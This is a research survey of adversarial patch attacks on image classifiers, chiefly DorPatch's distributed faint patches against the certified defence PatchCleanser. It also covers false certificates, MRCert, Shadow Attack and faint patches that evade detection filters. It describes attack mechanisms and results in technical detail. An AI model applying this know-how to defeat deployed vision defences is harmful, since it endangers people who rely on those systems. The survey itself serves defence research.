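| LaVAN (compact) | 6.2 | 86.3–90.6 | 82.8–86.7 | 76.2–81.6 |
| LOAP (compact) | 4.7 | 86.4–89.9 | 82.9–86.8 | 77.4–78.9 |
| IAP (compact, blended) | 36.7 | 78.1–80.9 | 71.5 | 61.1–63.7 |
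| RP2 (distributed) | 0.0 | 56.4–63.0 | 25.8–43.2 | 16.7–22.2 |
| DorPatch | 4.4 | 9.8–11.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

Without a defence, RP2 is the strongest attack at a 3% budget and fools the classifier on every image. PatchCleanser restores more than half of the correct labels under RP2, but only a few per cent under DorPatch. An attack's success against an undefended classifier is therefore a poor predictor of its success against masking.

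Some of the compact patches were also outside PatchCleanser's threat model. A square with a 12% budget is about 78 pixels wide. By PatchCleanser's formula, the masks in its 3% setting are 69 pixels wide, so none of them can cover the whole square. Accuracy in that setting was still 76.2% under LaVAN and 77.4% under LOAP. The guarantee did not apply, but the part of the patch that a mask left uncovered was usually too small to fool the classifier.

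Larger masks helped against RP2, as one would expect if masking destroys the patch's effect. With a 6% budget, accuracy rose from 25.8% in the 3% setting to 43.2% in the 12% setting. Under DorPatch, it stayed at 1.2% in all three settings.

The attacks ranked in the same order on the smaller images. With a 3% budget on CIFAR-10, PatchCleanser's accuracy was about 13% under DorPatch, 78% to 80% under RP2, and at least 92.7% under LaVAN and LOAP. On CIFAR-100, it was 6% to 7% under DorPatch, 40% to 44% under RP2, and about 60% under LaVAN and LOAP. With a 6% budget, DorPatch reduced accuracy to zero on CIFAR-10 and to 0.5% on CIFAR-100.

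He and colleagues also ran a targeted attack on ImageNet with a 3% budget and a randomly chosen wrong label for each image. The classifier gave the chosen label for 91.0% of the images, and PatchCleanser did not lower that share in any of its three settings. PatchCleanser gave the right label for at most 1.1%. Accuracy was lower than under the untargeted attack even though a targeted attack is harder, but He and colleagues had loosened the amplitude bound for the targeted one. Its patches changed the images 3.88 times as much on average, measured by the p = 2 distance, and were more visible. The faintness of the untargeted patches may therefore partly explain why PatchCleanser kept 10% accuracy against them.

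Some of these averages may come from fewer than 1,000 images. All the CIFAR-100 accuracies for LaVAN, LOAP and RP2 are multiples of 1/256, to the precision given, which suggests that those runs used 256 images. With a sample that small, chance could move a figure near 10% by almost four percentage points either way, but the gaps between DorPatch and the other attacks are far larger.

### What happens without dropout

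He and colleagues tested which parts of DorPatch matter by removing density regularisation and image dropout in turn and attacking PatchCleanser again on ImageNet with a 3% budget. The table gives robust accuracy (%) for each PatchCleanser setting, with RP2 and LaVAN for comparison.

| Attack | No defence | 3% setting | 6% setting | 12% setting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DorPatch | 4.4 | 10.2 | 9.8 | 11.2 |
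| DorPatch without density regularisation | 4.7 | 9.0 | 10.9 | 10.9 |
| DorPatch without image dropout | 4.7 | 86.7 | 89.8 | 89.1 |
| RP2 | 0.0 | 56.4 | 58.4 | 63.0 |
| LaVAN | 6.2 | 89.1 | 90.6 | 86.3 |

Without image dropout, DorPatch still fooled the undefended classifier on more than 95% of the images. Against PatchCleanser, it did no better than a compact patch in a random position, even though the density term still spread its faint tiles too widely for any single mask to cover.

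Such a patch is evidently very fragile. In the 3% setting, a mask hides about 9.5% of the picture, or roughly three of 30 evenly spread tiles, and a pair of masks hides about six. Losing so few tiles was usually enough for PatchCleanser to recover the true label. The way the search balances its terms may explain this. While the search is choosing colours, He and colleagues increase the weight on the structural loss whenever the patch is working. This pushes the colours towards smoother, less effective ones until the patch only just works, which without dropout means only just working on the unmasked picture.

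RP2 also lacks dropout, but it did cut PatchCleanser's accuracy, to between 56% and 63%. LaVAN and LOAP are the fairest comparison because, like RP2, they have no limit on amplitude. Accuracy was 23 to 33 points lower against RP2 than against those two attacks. He and colleagues attribute this gap to RP2's distributed patch, which is plausible, although RP2 also chooses its positions differently. A strong sticker may keep enough influence when a mask hides its neighbours, whereas a faint tile may only work together with the others. If so, the benefit of spreading a patch without preparing it for masks depends on amplitude. That benefit was about 30 points for RP2's conspicuous stickers and close to zero for DorPatch's faint tiles.

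Image dropout made a difference of 76 to 80 points, but the attack also needs a distributed patch. An attacker who used dropout to train one compact square of the size PatchCleanser protects against would still fail on every image with two-mask correctness, because some mask would hide the whole square. Dropout can only help if part of the patch stays visible under each mask.

Removing density regularisation changed accuracy by little more than one point in either direction, which could be due to chance. The tiles probably spread out even without the density term, because dropout discourages a patch from gathering in one place, where some of the random squares would erase most of it. The result therefore doesn't show whether spread itself matters. Density regularisation had a larger effect on the number of false certificates, mainly when PatchCleanser used large masks.

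### How much the attacker knows about the defence

In their paper and conference slides, He and colleagues describe an attacker with full access to the classifier but "no knowledge of any defense", including its characteristics and settings. Their method doesn't fit that description well, because they design parts of it around PatchCleanser. They introduce image dropout so that the patch will survive PatchCleanser's masks. They blank out one square in each copy of the image if the aim is a wrong answer, and two if the aim is a false certificate, because the certification test applies masks in pairs. They also target a single wrong label because PatchCleanser compares predictions.

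The claim does hold for the defence's settings. The search doesn't use PatchCleanser's mask positions or its procedure for choosing a label, and it did about equally well in all three settings. The squares blanked out during training each cover 1.5% to 12% of the picture. By PatchCleanser's formula, each of its 36 masks covers about 13.7% in the 6% setting and 20.7% in the 12% setting, so the patches also withstood masks larger than any single square in their training.

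The version with dropout better represents an attacker who knows that the defence hides rectangles and compares the results, but doesn't know the rectangles' size or position. The version without dropout gives a better estimate for an attacker who has never considered masking, and PatchCleanser kept 87% to 90% accuracy against it. Someone could still add random masking for an unrelated reason, such as expecting a branch to cover part of a sign.

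The attack is still fair, because certified defences are supposed to withstand attackers who know everything about them. An attacker who knew the 36 masks could optimise against them directly and might do better, so PatchCleanser's accuracy under the best distributed patch with a 3% budget could be lower than 10%.

### Other distributed attacks

Several studies have compared scattered and compact changes on classifiers without a masking defence. *Sparse patches adversarial attacks via extrapolating point-wise information* (Nemcovsky, Mendelson and Baskin, 2024) starts by changing every pixel, then reduces the number of changed pixels in several steps. Each step keeps the pixels that contribute most, averaged over many random selections, and optimises their changes again. On an ordinary ResNet-50, changing 128 single pixels (about 0.26% of the picture) fooled the classifier on every image.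 Pieces of 2 by 2 or 4 by 4 pixels did somewhat worse for the same total number of pixels. This is partly because any arrangement of 2-by-2 pieces is also an arrangement of single pixels, but not the reverse.

During the search, Nemcovsky and colleagues also switch off random pixels so that the changes still work if some are later removed. This resembles image dropout, but it removes scattered points rather than whole blocks. They did not test the changes against masks.

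*Sparse vs Contiguous Adversarial Pixel Perturbations in Multimodal Models* (Botocan, Meier and Dolamic, 2024) tested attacks that changed at most 16 pixels and used only the classifier's output probabilities. The attacks were run on six models, with 100 images each. Scattered pixels were generally the most effective on five of the models. On CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, 16 scattered pixels produced the attacker's chosen wrong label for 68% of the images, compared with 50% for a 4-by-4 block.

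The exception was ALIGN, another model of this type, where a 4-by-4 block was the best attack and caused a wrong label on 99% of the images. Botocan and colleagues suggest that a block does more damage in convolutional networks like ALIGN's, while scattered pixels reach more of a vision transformer's tiles. But ResNet-50 is also convolutional, and scattered pixels worked best on it. Whether scattering the pixels helps against an undefended classifier seems to depend on the model, and these results don't show how well the attacks would work when part of the image is masked.

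*SpaNN* (2025), which presents a method for detecting several patches at once, reports that two or four patches fooled image classifiers more often than one patch of the same total area. The researchers used copies of an existing patch that had been trained in random positions, so each copy could have an effect by itself. They did not optimise the copies to work together.

Later attacks give the attacker more control over the pieces. In *IMPACT*, Yang, Zuo and colleagues (2025) choose the number, shape, position and content of several patches without using gradients and, like He and colleagues, finish by refining only the content. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025) uses gradients and combines a penalty on groups of pixels with one on the largest change, much as DorPatch combines group sparsity with an amplitude bound. In *Human-Imperceptible Physical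 Adversarial Attack for NIR Face Recognition Models* (2025), the attacker searches jointly for the shapes and positions of several patches, again without gradients. The stated aims of these three attacks are greater effectiveness, less visible patches or a better understanding of the classifier, not survival under masks.

Recent tests of defences have not filled the gap. *MRCert* (2026) introduces a masking defence and compares it with PatchCleanser under a strong gradient attack on 500 images per dataset, but the attack uses a single square patch 16 or 32 pixels wide. Saxena and colleagues also used only one patch per traffic sign in their November 2026 tests of PatchCleanser. *Filtered-ViT* (2025) describes a defence against several patches and tests it with up to four, each covering 1% to 4% of the image. These patches are compact and always in the corners, so the attacker can't choose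 the best positions.

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have independently replicated DorPatch's results against PatchCleanser, although He and colleagues have released their code. The evidence that a distributed patch can defeat a certified defence in practice therefore comes largely from their study. They attacked only one certified defence, PatchCleanser, and tested it only with ResNet classifiers.

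## Wrong predictions that pass the certification test

Under the DorPatch attack, between 43% and 88% of PatchCleanser's wrong answers on ImageNet also passed its certification test. A user who trusted the test would have thought those answers were guaranteed to be right. PatchCleanser's proof is correct, but the test proves less about a picture from a camera than about a labelled picture from a test set.

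### Certification without a true label

PatchCleanser's standard certification test requires a clean image and its true label, so a wrong prediction cannot pass it. Xiang and colleagues do not aim to guarantee the result for "individual images in the wild".

A camera supplies no labels. Anyone who wants a certificate for a new picture must replace the true label with something the system can compute. *MRCert* follows earlier work on attack detection and uses the classifier's own prediction for the unmasked picture:

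f(x̂ ⊙ m₀ ⊙ m₁) = f(x̂) for all masks m₀ and m₁ in the set

Here x̂ is the input, which may be clean or attacked. He et al. use nearly the same test and count a picture as certified if the predictions agree in both rounds of masking.

PatchCleanser's theorem about this agreement test holds for any label, not only the true one. If all the masked predictions are "speed limit", PatchCleanser will return "speed limit" for this picture and for every picture that differs from it by one patch of the assumed size.

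If the attacker used one such patch, the clean picture is among those pictures, because putting the original pixels back changes only that one square. PatchCleanser would therefore return "speed limit" for the clean picture too, so the patch did not change the answer. *MRCert* credits this argument to Yatsura and colleagues. The answer may still be wrong if PatchCleanser mislabels the clean picture.

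The argument fails for a patch made of thirty tiles, because restoring the clean picture means changing thirty separate places, which a single square patch can't do. The test still proves that one more square patch would not change the "speed limit" prediction, but that prediction is wrong because the sign is a stop sign.

### How often wrong answers passed

He and colleagues measure the problem with the certified rate of patched examples, or CRPE:

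CRPE = attacked pictures with a wrong answer that passes the test / all attacked pictures

For each of PatchCleanser's three settings on ImageNet, the table gives the share of wrong answers and then the CRPE, both in per cent. The compact attacks are LaVAN, LOAP and IAP.

| Attack and budget | 3% setting | 6% setting | 12% setting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DorPatch, 3% | 89.8 / 49.8 | 90.2 / 44.9 | 88.8 / 38.1 |
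| DorPatch, 6% | 98.8 / 80.9 | 98.8 / 69.7 | 98.8 / 57.6 |
| DorPatch, 12% | 99.0 / 87.1 | 99.0 / 83.1 | 99.0 / 75.8 |
| RP2, 3% | 43.6 / 0.8 | 41.6 / 0.4 | 37.0 / 0.0 |
| RP2, 12% | 83.3 / 5.5 | 80.2 / 2.5 | 77.8 / 0.8 |
| Compact attacks, 12% | 22.6–38.9 / 0.0 | 21.1–36.8 / 0.0 | 18.4–36.3 / 0.0 |

RP2's stickers caused many wrong answers at a 12% budget, but at most 5.5% of the attacked pictures passed the agreement test. The compact patches never produced a false certificate at any budget. Against these attacks, the test usually flagged the attack even when PatchCleanser's answer was wrong.

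A false certificate is harder to get than a wrong answer, because a single differing prediction under any pair of masks prevents it. That probably explains why the CRPE fell as the masks grew while the share of wrong answers barely changed. Two masks together can hide up to 19% of the picture in the 3% setting and up to 41% in the 12% setting, where they cover more of DorPatch's tiles.

The results were similar on the smaller images in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. With a 3% budget, DorPatch's CRPE was 33.0% to 40.6% on CIFAR-10 and 39.7% to 61.7% on CIFAR-100. With a 12% budget, it was at least 76% on both datasets. RP2's CRPE never exceeded 1.6%.

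An attacker can also choose which wrong label is certified. In the targeted attack on ImageNet, with a 3% budget and a more visible patch, the CRPE was 46.6%, 22.3% and 29.6% in the three settings. He et al. do not explain why it was lowest in the second.

Without image dropout, which trains the patch on partly hidden copies of the picture, the CRPE fell to zero in all three settings. Removing the density term, which spreads the tiles evenly, lowered the CRPE by 2.3, 6.4 and 11.2 points. This drop was largest with the largest masks, presumably because two of them can cover most of a cluster of tiles.

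The choice of solver made a bigger difference. With a 12% budget, the CRPE in PatchCleanser's 12% setting was 16.1% for the SAPF solver and 75.8% for the two-stage method, although accuracy was nearly the same. Accuracy under attack is therefore a poor indicator of how many false certificates an attack produces.

He and colleagues report that DorPatch's CRPE is comparable to, and mostly higher than, the share of clean pictures that PatchCleanser certifies. The comparison somewhat favours the attack because their sample contained only pictures the classifier had labelled correctly, while the clean rate covers a whole test set. But even roughly equal rates would make the certificate nearly useless for telling attacked pictures from clean ones.

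Suppose that 1 in 100 pictures carries an attack and that a system certifies 60% of clean pictures. Out of 10,000 pictures, 5,940 clean ones pass. If the attack has a CRPE of 50%, 50 attacked pictures also pass, so a certified picture has a 0.8% chance of carrying an attack, hardly lower than the 1% before the test. If the CRPE is 0.8%, about one attacked picture passes, and the chance falls below 0.02%.

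### Why one compact patch cannot pass

Property 1 in *MRCert* partly explains the zeros for compact patches. If a clean picture x passes the agreement test, and a patch within the threat model produces an attacked version x′ that the classifier labels differently, so that f(x′) ≠ f(x), then x′ cannot pass the test.

The proof takes three steps:

1. Some mask m\* hides the whole patch, so x′ ⊙ m\* = x ⊙ m\*.
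2. Because x passes the test, f(x ⊙ m\*) = f(x). The attacked picture therefore also gets the label f(x) under m\*.
3. The unmasked attacked picture has a different label. Its predictions disagree, and it fails the test.

The second step requires only that the clean picture keeps its label under the mask that hides the patch, so the conclusion also holds for many pictures that have no certificate themselves. Inside the threat model, an attacker can get a false certificate only if the classifier mislabels the clean picture, either as it is or with m\* covering part of it. *MRCert* notes the first possibility as a weakness of less accurate defences, because they mislabel more clean pictures.

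Property 1 doesn't explain every zero in the table. In the 3% setting, the compact squares with a 12% budget were too wide for the masks to cover completely. They failed the test only because hiding most of the square was enough to change the label.

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) deals with small changes to the whole input, but it sets a useful goal for deployed systems. Under any attack within the stated limit, either the prediction should stay the same or the defence should withhold its certificate. By Property 1, the agreement test meets this goal for compact patches on pictures that pass when clean. DorPatch changes the prediction and often keeps the certificate. On pictures that pass when clean, it can do this only because its patch lies outside the threat model.

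Property 1 also means that even when PatchCleanser recovers the right label from an attacked picture, the agreement test can't certify it, because the classifier still gives the unmasked picture the attacker's label. A single compact patch is therefore enough to remove the certificate.

### Certifying attacked pictures with MRCert

MRCert is a defence that can recover the right label from a picture with one patch and also certify that label. It must allow for an attacker who adds a second patch, so the picture differs from the clean one in two places. Using more masks in the same agreement test doesn't help, because the test would still compare every masked prediction with the label of the attacked picture.

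The solution is type-specific masking, which applies different conditions to pictures that appear clean and pictures that appear attacked. The defence chooses a label as follows:

1. If the prediction stays the same under every pair of masks, treat the picture as clean and return that prediction.
2. Otherwise, look for a first mask after which no two further masks change the prediction. If there is one, treat the picture as having one patch and return the prediction under that first mask.
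3. Otherwise, look for two masks after which no two further masks change the prediction. If there are such masks, return the prediction under them, without a certificate.
4. If all of this fails, return the unmasked prediction, also without a certificate.

An answer from step 1 gets a certificate if the prediction also stays the same under every combination of three masks. An answer from step 2 gets one if there is a first mask after which the prediction stays the same under any three more. This second condition does not depend on the attacked picture's own label, so Property 1 no longer prevents a wrong answer from being certified.

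If a clean picture keeps its label under every combination of four masks, a defender knows in advance that every version of it with one patch will get the same label and a certificate. One of the four masks hides the patch, and the other three are the ones in the condition for step 2. *MRCert* reports the share of pictures that meet this requirement and have the right label as round-trip certified accuracy. On ImageNet, it is 38.7% for patches 16 pixels wide and 15.6% for patches 32 pixels wide.

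The researchers also compared MRCert with PatchCURE, a faster successor to PatchCleanser, on attacked ImageNet pictures, using the same underlying classifier for both. Adversarial certified accuracy is the share of pictures that the defence labels correctly and certifies, among the attacked pictures that the undefended classifier gets wrong.

| Result on attacked ImageNet pictures (%) | MRCert, 16 pixels | PatchCURE, 16 pixels | MRCert, 32 pixels | PatchCURE, 32 pixels |
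| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right label | 62.4 | 67.6 | 49.0 | 62.2 |
| Right label with a certificate | 44.2 | 12.8 | 24.8 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial certified accuracy | 35.1 | 0.0 | 24.8 | 0.0 |

PatchCURE's results fit Property 1. With the smaller patch, the undefended classifier still labelled 14.6% of the attacked pictures correctly, and PatchCURE certified only pictures in that group. With the larger patch, the classifier got every picture wrong, and PatchCURE certified none.

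MRCert trades some accuracy for the ability to certify attacked pictures. With the larger patch, it returned the right label 13 percentage points less often than PatchCURE. It also certified fewer clean pictures, 39.5% against 53.4%, because it requires agreement under more masks.

Defences that vote among strips of the picture could already certify attacked pictures, since their test depends only on the winning label's lead in votes. Column smoothing with 19-pixel bands requires a lead of more than 100 votes against a 32-pixel patch, and an attack can reduce the lead by up to 100. A clean picture therefore needs a lead of more than 200 to guarantee a certificate after the attack. A newer voting defence in the *MRCert* comparison had a round-trip certified accuracy of 12.1% for this patch size and labelled 71.4% of clean pictures correctly, about ten points fewer than MRCert.

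None of these tests included a distributed patch, and the attacker optimised the single square without knowing how MRCert chooses a label. The 35.1% therefore doesn't measure how MRCert would perform against DorPatch, and MRCert's theorems don't cover distributed patches either.

An occlusion-robust patch could in principle get a false certificate from MRCert if the wrong label survived every combination of three masks, or any three more masks after one particular first mask. An attacker could train DorPatch's patches against three or four blanked-out squares instead of two. More masks should make the attack harder, but perhaps not by much. Three of PatchCleanser's 64-pixel masks hide at most about 24% of a picture, and DorPatch's 3% patches still had a CRPE of 38.1% when two larger masks could hide 41%. The comparison is rough, because MRCert applies its masks inside a vision transformer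 and DorPatch's results are for ResNet classifiers.

*MRCert* sketches an extension to N patches but leaves the proof and implementation to later work. Attacked pictures would be guaranteed a certificate only if the clean picture kept its label under every combination of 2N masks. With 36 masks that together cover the picture, as in PatchCleanser, N = 18 would mean applying all of them at once, so the model would have to give the right label to a completely blank picture.

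### Spoofed certificates before DorPatch

False certificates are older than DorPatch. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, produced them for defences against small changes to the whole picture. One of their targets was randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of a picture and returns the most common label. The larger the majority, the larger the certified radius:

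R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p is a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R is 0.64. The defence returns the same label for every picture within 0.64 of the original, where distance is the square root of the summed squared changes.

Ghiasi and colleagues' Shadow Attack makes changes larger than this radius but keeps them hard to notice. It penalises rough textures, shifts in overall colour, and differences between the changes to red, green and blue, rather than limiting the total change. The result looks like a soft change in lighting. To get a large majority for the wrong label, Ghiasi and colleagues optimise the change over a batch of 400 noisy copies of the image, much as He and colleagues optimise a patch over 128 partly hidden copies.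 Both attacks optimise against the kind of random change that the certification test uses.

On CIFAR-10, the wrong labels had larger certified radii on average than the labels of unmodified pictures at all four noise levels. At σ = 0.5, the average was 0.65 for wrong labels and 0.47 for unmodified pictures. Ghiasi and colleagues describe this as a general result, but their ImageNet figures don't support that. The average radii were about equal at the lowest noise level (0.31 for attacked pictures and 0.30 for unmodified ones) and clearly smaller for attacked pictures at the highest (0.64 compared with 1.04). To save computing time, Ghiasi and colleagues tried only ten of the 999 possible wrong labels on ImageNet, so a fuller search might have found larger radii.

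They also attacked CROWN-IBP, a way of training networks so that interval bounds can certify their predictions. With a limit of 8/255 per pixel on CIFAR-10, about 33% of attacked pictures were certified with the wrong label, while only about 28% of natural pictures were certified with the right one.

The attacked pictures do not contradict the theorem. If the clean picture lay within the certified radius of the attacked one, both would have the same label. Their labels differ, so the Shadow Attack must have changed the picture by more than the radius. DorPatch also makes changes that the proof does not cover, but it does so by spreading out the changed pixels.

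Vo, Haq and colleagues (2026), in *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates*, reduced the size of the change needed to get a wrong label certified. Their attack finds the objects or areas that most affect the classifier's prediction and changes only the pixels inside their natural outlines. They tested it on ImageNet against randomised smoothing with a single network, with an ensemble, and with a denoiser that cleans the image first. It produced certified wrong labels with much smaller changes than the Shadow Attack. It could also produce a label the attacker chose, though less easily. The denoiser gave the best protection. Smaller changes make a false certificate harder to notice, but the total change cannot be smaller than the certified radius.

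### Whether DorPatch breaks a certificate

He et al. call all certified defences that rely on a bounded patch "practically evadable". The proofs assume one compact patch, but an attacker can glue several pieces to an object. They also regard false certificates as a more serious threat than ordinary errors, because a certificate gives users a reason to trust the wrong answer.

The reply is that no theorem has failed, because Xiang and colleagues prove nothing about thirty scattered tiles. They also never offered the agreement test as proof that an unlabelled picture has the right label. On this view, the CRPE measures a misuse of their certificate. Ghiasi and colleagues and Vo and colleagues later spoofed certificates for other defences. Both groups also say that their attacks leave the certificates valid, and warn only against treating a certificate as a sign that the label is correct.

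This defence of the theorem is right, but it means that a certificate applies only to labelled test pictures and gives no assurance about any particular picture that a system handles in use. Researchers want that assurance, and He and colleagues tested a natural way of using PatchCleanser to get it, even if its developers had not recommended that use. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* describes the Shadow Attack's pictures as "technically outside the adversarial model" but accepts that they get past the defence.

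Much of the disagreement comes from the word "certified". Designers of defences use it to mean that no change of a stated kind will alter the answer, but users may well think it means the answer is right. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) lists the expectations that "guaranteed" robustness creates among users as a security risk in its own right. The risk is greatest where software acts on the certificate automatically, for example by sending only uncertified pictures to a person for review. Half or more of the pictures attacked with DorPatch might then never reach a human reviewer.

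He and colleagues' claim about all such defences goes further than their evidence, which comes from PatchCleanser. PatchCleanser's agreement test checks whether the label stays the same when part of the picture is hidden, which is exactly the property that image dropout produces. To get a wrong label certified by a defence that counts votes from narrow strips, an attacker would instead have to make many strips, each containing only a small part of the patch, vote for that label by a wide margin. DorPatch's tiles can reach all of those strips, but nobody has shown that they can produce enough wrong votes.

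## Experiments with faint patches against defences without a certificate

PatchCleanser's masks erase a patch whatever its colours, so an attacker gains nothing against them by making the patch faint. Many defences without a certificate instead search the picture for signs of a patch and remove what they find, so a patch that the search misses stays in place. In experiments, faint patches have often escaped the search, even when they were in one piece.

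### What these defences look for

Local Gradient Smoothing detects sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. If an attacker can change each pixel by at most ε, the difference between two neighbours can change by at most 2ε. With ε = 16/255, that is about 13% of the full brightness range, whereas an unrestricted patch can put black next to white. DorPatch limits only the total change, so it relies on its structural loss to keep single pixels from standing out.

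Themis looks for clusters of strong activations in the network's first layer. That layer computes weighted sums of nearby pixels, so a faint patch changes its activations only slightly. Other defences, such as Digital Watermarking and *Jujutsu* (2021), start from a saliency map, which marks the pixels that matter most to the prediction. A faint patch may still stand out on this map, because it can change the prediction only if the classifier is very sensitive to its small changes. The DorPatch paper shows saliency maps in which most of the patch's tiles lie in areas of low importance, but only for a few pictures.

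A third group of defences looks for unusual texture. Jedi measures entropy, which is high where pixel values vary unpredictably, and SAC uses a network trained to outline patches. A faint patch keeps most of the original texture, so its entropy stays close to that of the clean picture, and a network trained on colourful patches may not recognise it.

Spreading the patch out can also weaken some of these signals, because Digital Watermarking relies on dense clusters and Jedi discards scattered high-entropy spots before masking.

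Most of these searches also depend on a threshold. *SpaNN* counted strong activations and high-entropy regions in 3,334 ImageNet pictures and in versions of them with one, two and four patches. These counts separated attacked pictures from clean ones at some thresholds but not at others. An attacker who knows the threshold can try to make the attacked picture look normal at that value. SpaNN therefore applies 20 thresholds and uses a small network to examine how the clusters of strong activations change from one to the next.

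### DorPatch against two filters

He et al. tested DorPatch and two compact attacks on a DenseNet classifier for ImageNet, with a 3% budget. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent, or clean accuracy where there was no attack.

| Defence | No attack | LaVAN | LOAP | DorPatch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100.0 | 7.4 | 4.7 | 3.1 |
| Local Gradient Smoothing | 96.0 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 35.9 |
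| Digital Watermarking | 90.9 | 98.7 | 98.4 | 19.6 |

With either filter, accuracy was higher under the compact attacks than on clean pictures. Chiang and colleagues found the same pattern with Digital Watermarking on CIFAR-10.

The compact attacks were not designed to avoid the filters. Compact patches optimised with the filters in place defeat both, so an attacker doesn't need a faint patch to get past them. DorPatch got past both filters without running either during its search, but its design took some account of them, because He and colleagues wanted its smooth structures to survive the suppression of large image gradients.

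The table doesn't isolate the effect of low amplitude, because DorPatch is fainter than LaVAN but also spread out and trained to survive masking. Spreading and mask training should both help against Digital Watermarking, and He and colleagues attribute DorPatch's result against that defence to its ability to survive partial removal. They did not test RP2 against the filters. Its stickers are separate but conspicuous, so that test would have helped to distinguish the causes.

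They did vary the weight on the structural loss, with Local Gradient Smoothing as the defence:

| Weight on the structural loss | Robust accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 75.5 |
| 0.0001 | 50.3 |
| 0.001 | 37.9 |
| adjusted during the search | 35.9 |

Without the structural loss, the filter recovered the right label for about three quarters of the pictures, even though DorPatch still limited the total change. The structural loss therefore accounts for about 40 points of the 64-point gap between LaVAN and DorPatch, and the amplitude limit, the spread and the training against masks together account for the other 24. Smoothness seems to matter more here than the size of the change, which makes sense because the filter compares pixels with their neighbours and has no access to the original picture.

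The structural loss also has a drawback for the attacker because it moves tiles into busy areas, where Local Gradient Smoothing suppresses the most. He and colleagues give this as a reason the filter held up better than PatchCleanser, whose accuracy was about 10% at the same budget, although on a different classifier. They expect tiles in plainer areas to get past the filter more often but be slightly easier to see.

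### DorPatch against adversarially trained classifiers

Adversarial training teaches a network to label attacked pictures correctly. It doesn't search for a patch, so a faint patch gains no advantage from being hard to detect. Faintness may even be a disadvantage if the network has learned to ignore small changes.

He et al. attacked two such networks on CIFAR-10, neither trained on DorPatch. The WRN-28-4 was trained on images with changes of up to 8/255 to every pixel, and the ResNet-110 on images with compact patches of 11 by 11 pixels, about 12% of the picture. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent for four DorPatch budgets.

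| Network and training | 1.5% | 3% | 6% | 12% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WRN-28-4, ordinary | 10.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| WRN-28-4, whole-image changes | 70.7 | 57.3 | 31.4 | 13.0 |
| ResNet-110, ordinary | 11.9 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| ResNet-110, compact patches | 64.7 | 29.6 | 7.0 | 0.9 |

Training on faint changes to the whole image helped more than training on compact patches, especially at the larger budgets. This would make sense if DorPatch affects the network more like weak noise than like a compact patch. However, the two networks also differ in architecture, so the comparison is only suggestive.

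At a 3% budget, 57.3% is far above PatchCleanser's roughly 13% on CIFAR-10, again with a different network. Both figures cover only pictures that the network labelled correctly before the attack, so they don't show whether adversarial training lowers clean accuracy.

He and colleagues expect training on pictures made by DorPatch to work better still, but they consider it computationally demanding and did not try it. DorPatch's search takes up to 10,000 steps with 128 masked copies each, so generating one training picture could require 1.28 million runs of the network.

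### A faint patch in one piece

Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, describe the Invisible Adversarial Patch, which is unrelated to the 2022 attack, also called IAP, that served as a baseline for DorPatch. The 2025 patch is faint but not distributed. It is a single square of 84 by 84 pixels, which covers 14% of the picture. The attacker has full access to the classifier and tries to make it output a specific wrong label.

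The attack first chooses where to put the square. For each position, it adds up

G = Σ J / S

over the pixels inside. J is large where the picture supports the true label, according to a method called Grad-CAM. S is large where people would easily notice a change:

S = 1 / (σ + c)

Here c is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and σ measures how much the picture varies around the pixel. σ is the square root of the variation along the row or along the column, whichever is smaller. A straight horizontal edge varies from top to bottom but hardly at all from left to right, so σ is small and the attack tends to avoid it. Foliage varies in both directions, so σ is larger. The square with the highest G therefore covers an area that matters to the classifier and has a busy texture.

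The attack then adjusts the pixels to minimise

w₁ × loss for the chosen label − w₂ × loss for the true label + w₃ × D

where D is the average of S times the size of each pixel's change. The same change therefore costs more in a clear sky than in foliage. Each step multiplies a pixel's red, green and blue values by the same factor:

new value = old value × (1 − η g / S)

where η is the step size and g is the gradient averaged over the three colours. A pixel with the values 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 might become 0.66, 0.33 and 0.11, which is brighter but has the same hue. A completely black pixel can't change at all. When Dutta and Zhang replaced this rule with Adam, a standard optimiser, the attack succeeded slightly more often but the patches were much easier to see.

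Unlike DorPatch, the attack has no fixed limit on amplitude. Dutta and Zhang argue that forcing a chosen label takes large changes, and that an attacker should put them where people are unlikely to notice them. They compare the patched area with the same area of the original using SSIM, which compares structure and is 1 for identical pictures, and LPIPS, which uses a neural network and is 0 for identical pictures.

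They also tested MPGD, a compact patch that changes each pixel by at most 16/255. In a study, 28 people with a background in machine learning saw attacked and clean pictures side by side. They picked out the attacked picture 94.5% of the time for MPGD and 4.2% for the Invisible Adversarial Patch. Limiting each pixel's change therefore doesn't ensure that people will overlook a patch.

The table gives these measures for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, then the percentage of pictures still classified as "toaster", the attacker's label, after each defence. GDPA blends a generated patch into the picture. DIFFender and DiffPAD use image generators to find patches and restore the area underneath.

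| | LaVAN | GDPA | MPGD | Invisible Adversarial Patch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SSIM | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| LPIPS | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| No defence | 100.0 | 93.7 | 97.8 | 99.5 |
| Jedi | 50.9 | 67.1 | 68.2 | 78.6 |
| Jujutsu | 0.3 | 94.0 | 95.1 | 99.8 |
| SAC | 3.8 | 7.4 | 11.6 | 100.0 |
| Digital Watermarking | 54.0 | 1.3 | 79.0 | 89.8 |
| DIFFender | 53.2 | 57.0 | 95.7 | 99.8 |
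| DiffPAD | 39.8 | 52.1 | 92.1 | 98.6 |

Comparing LaVAN with MPGD gives the best estimate of the effect of low amplitude, because both use compact patches and differ mainly in MPGD's limit on how much each pixel can change. MPGD had a higher success rate than LaVAN against all six defences, by 8 percentage points against SAC and by 17 to 95 points against the others. SAC still stopped most MPGD patches, which were visible to people, but it stopped none of the Invisible Adversarial Patches.

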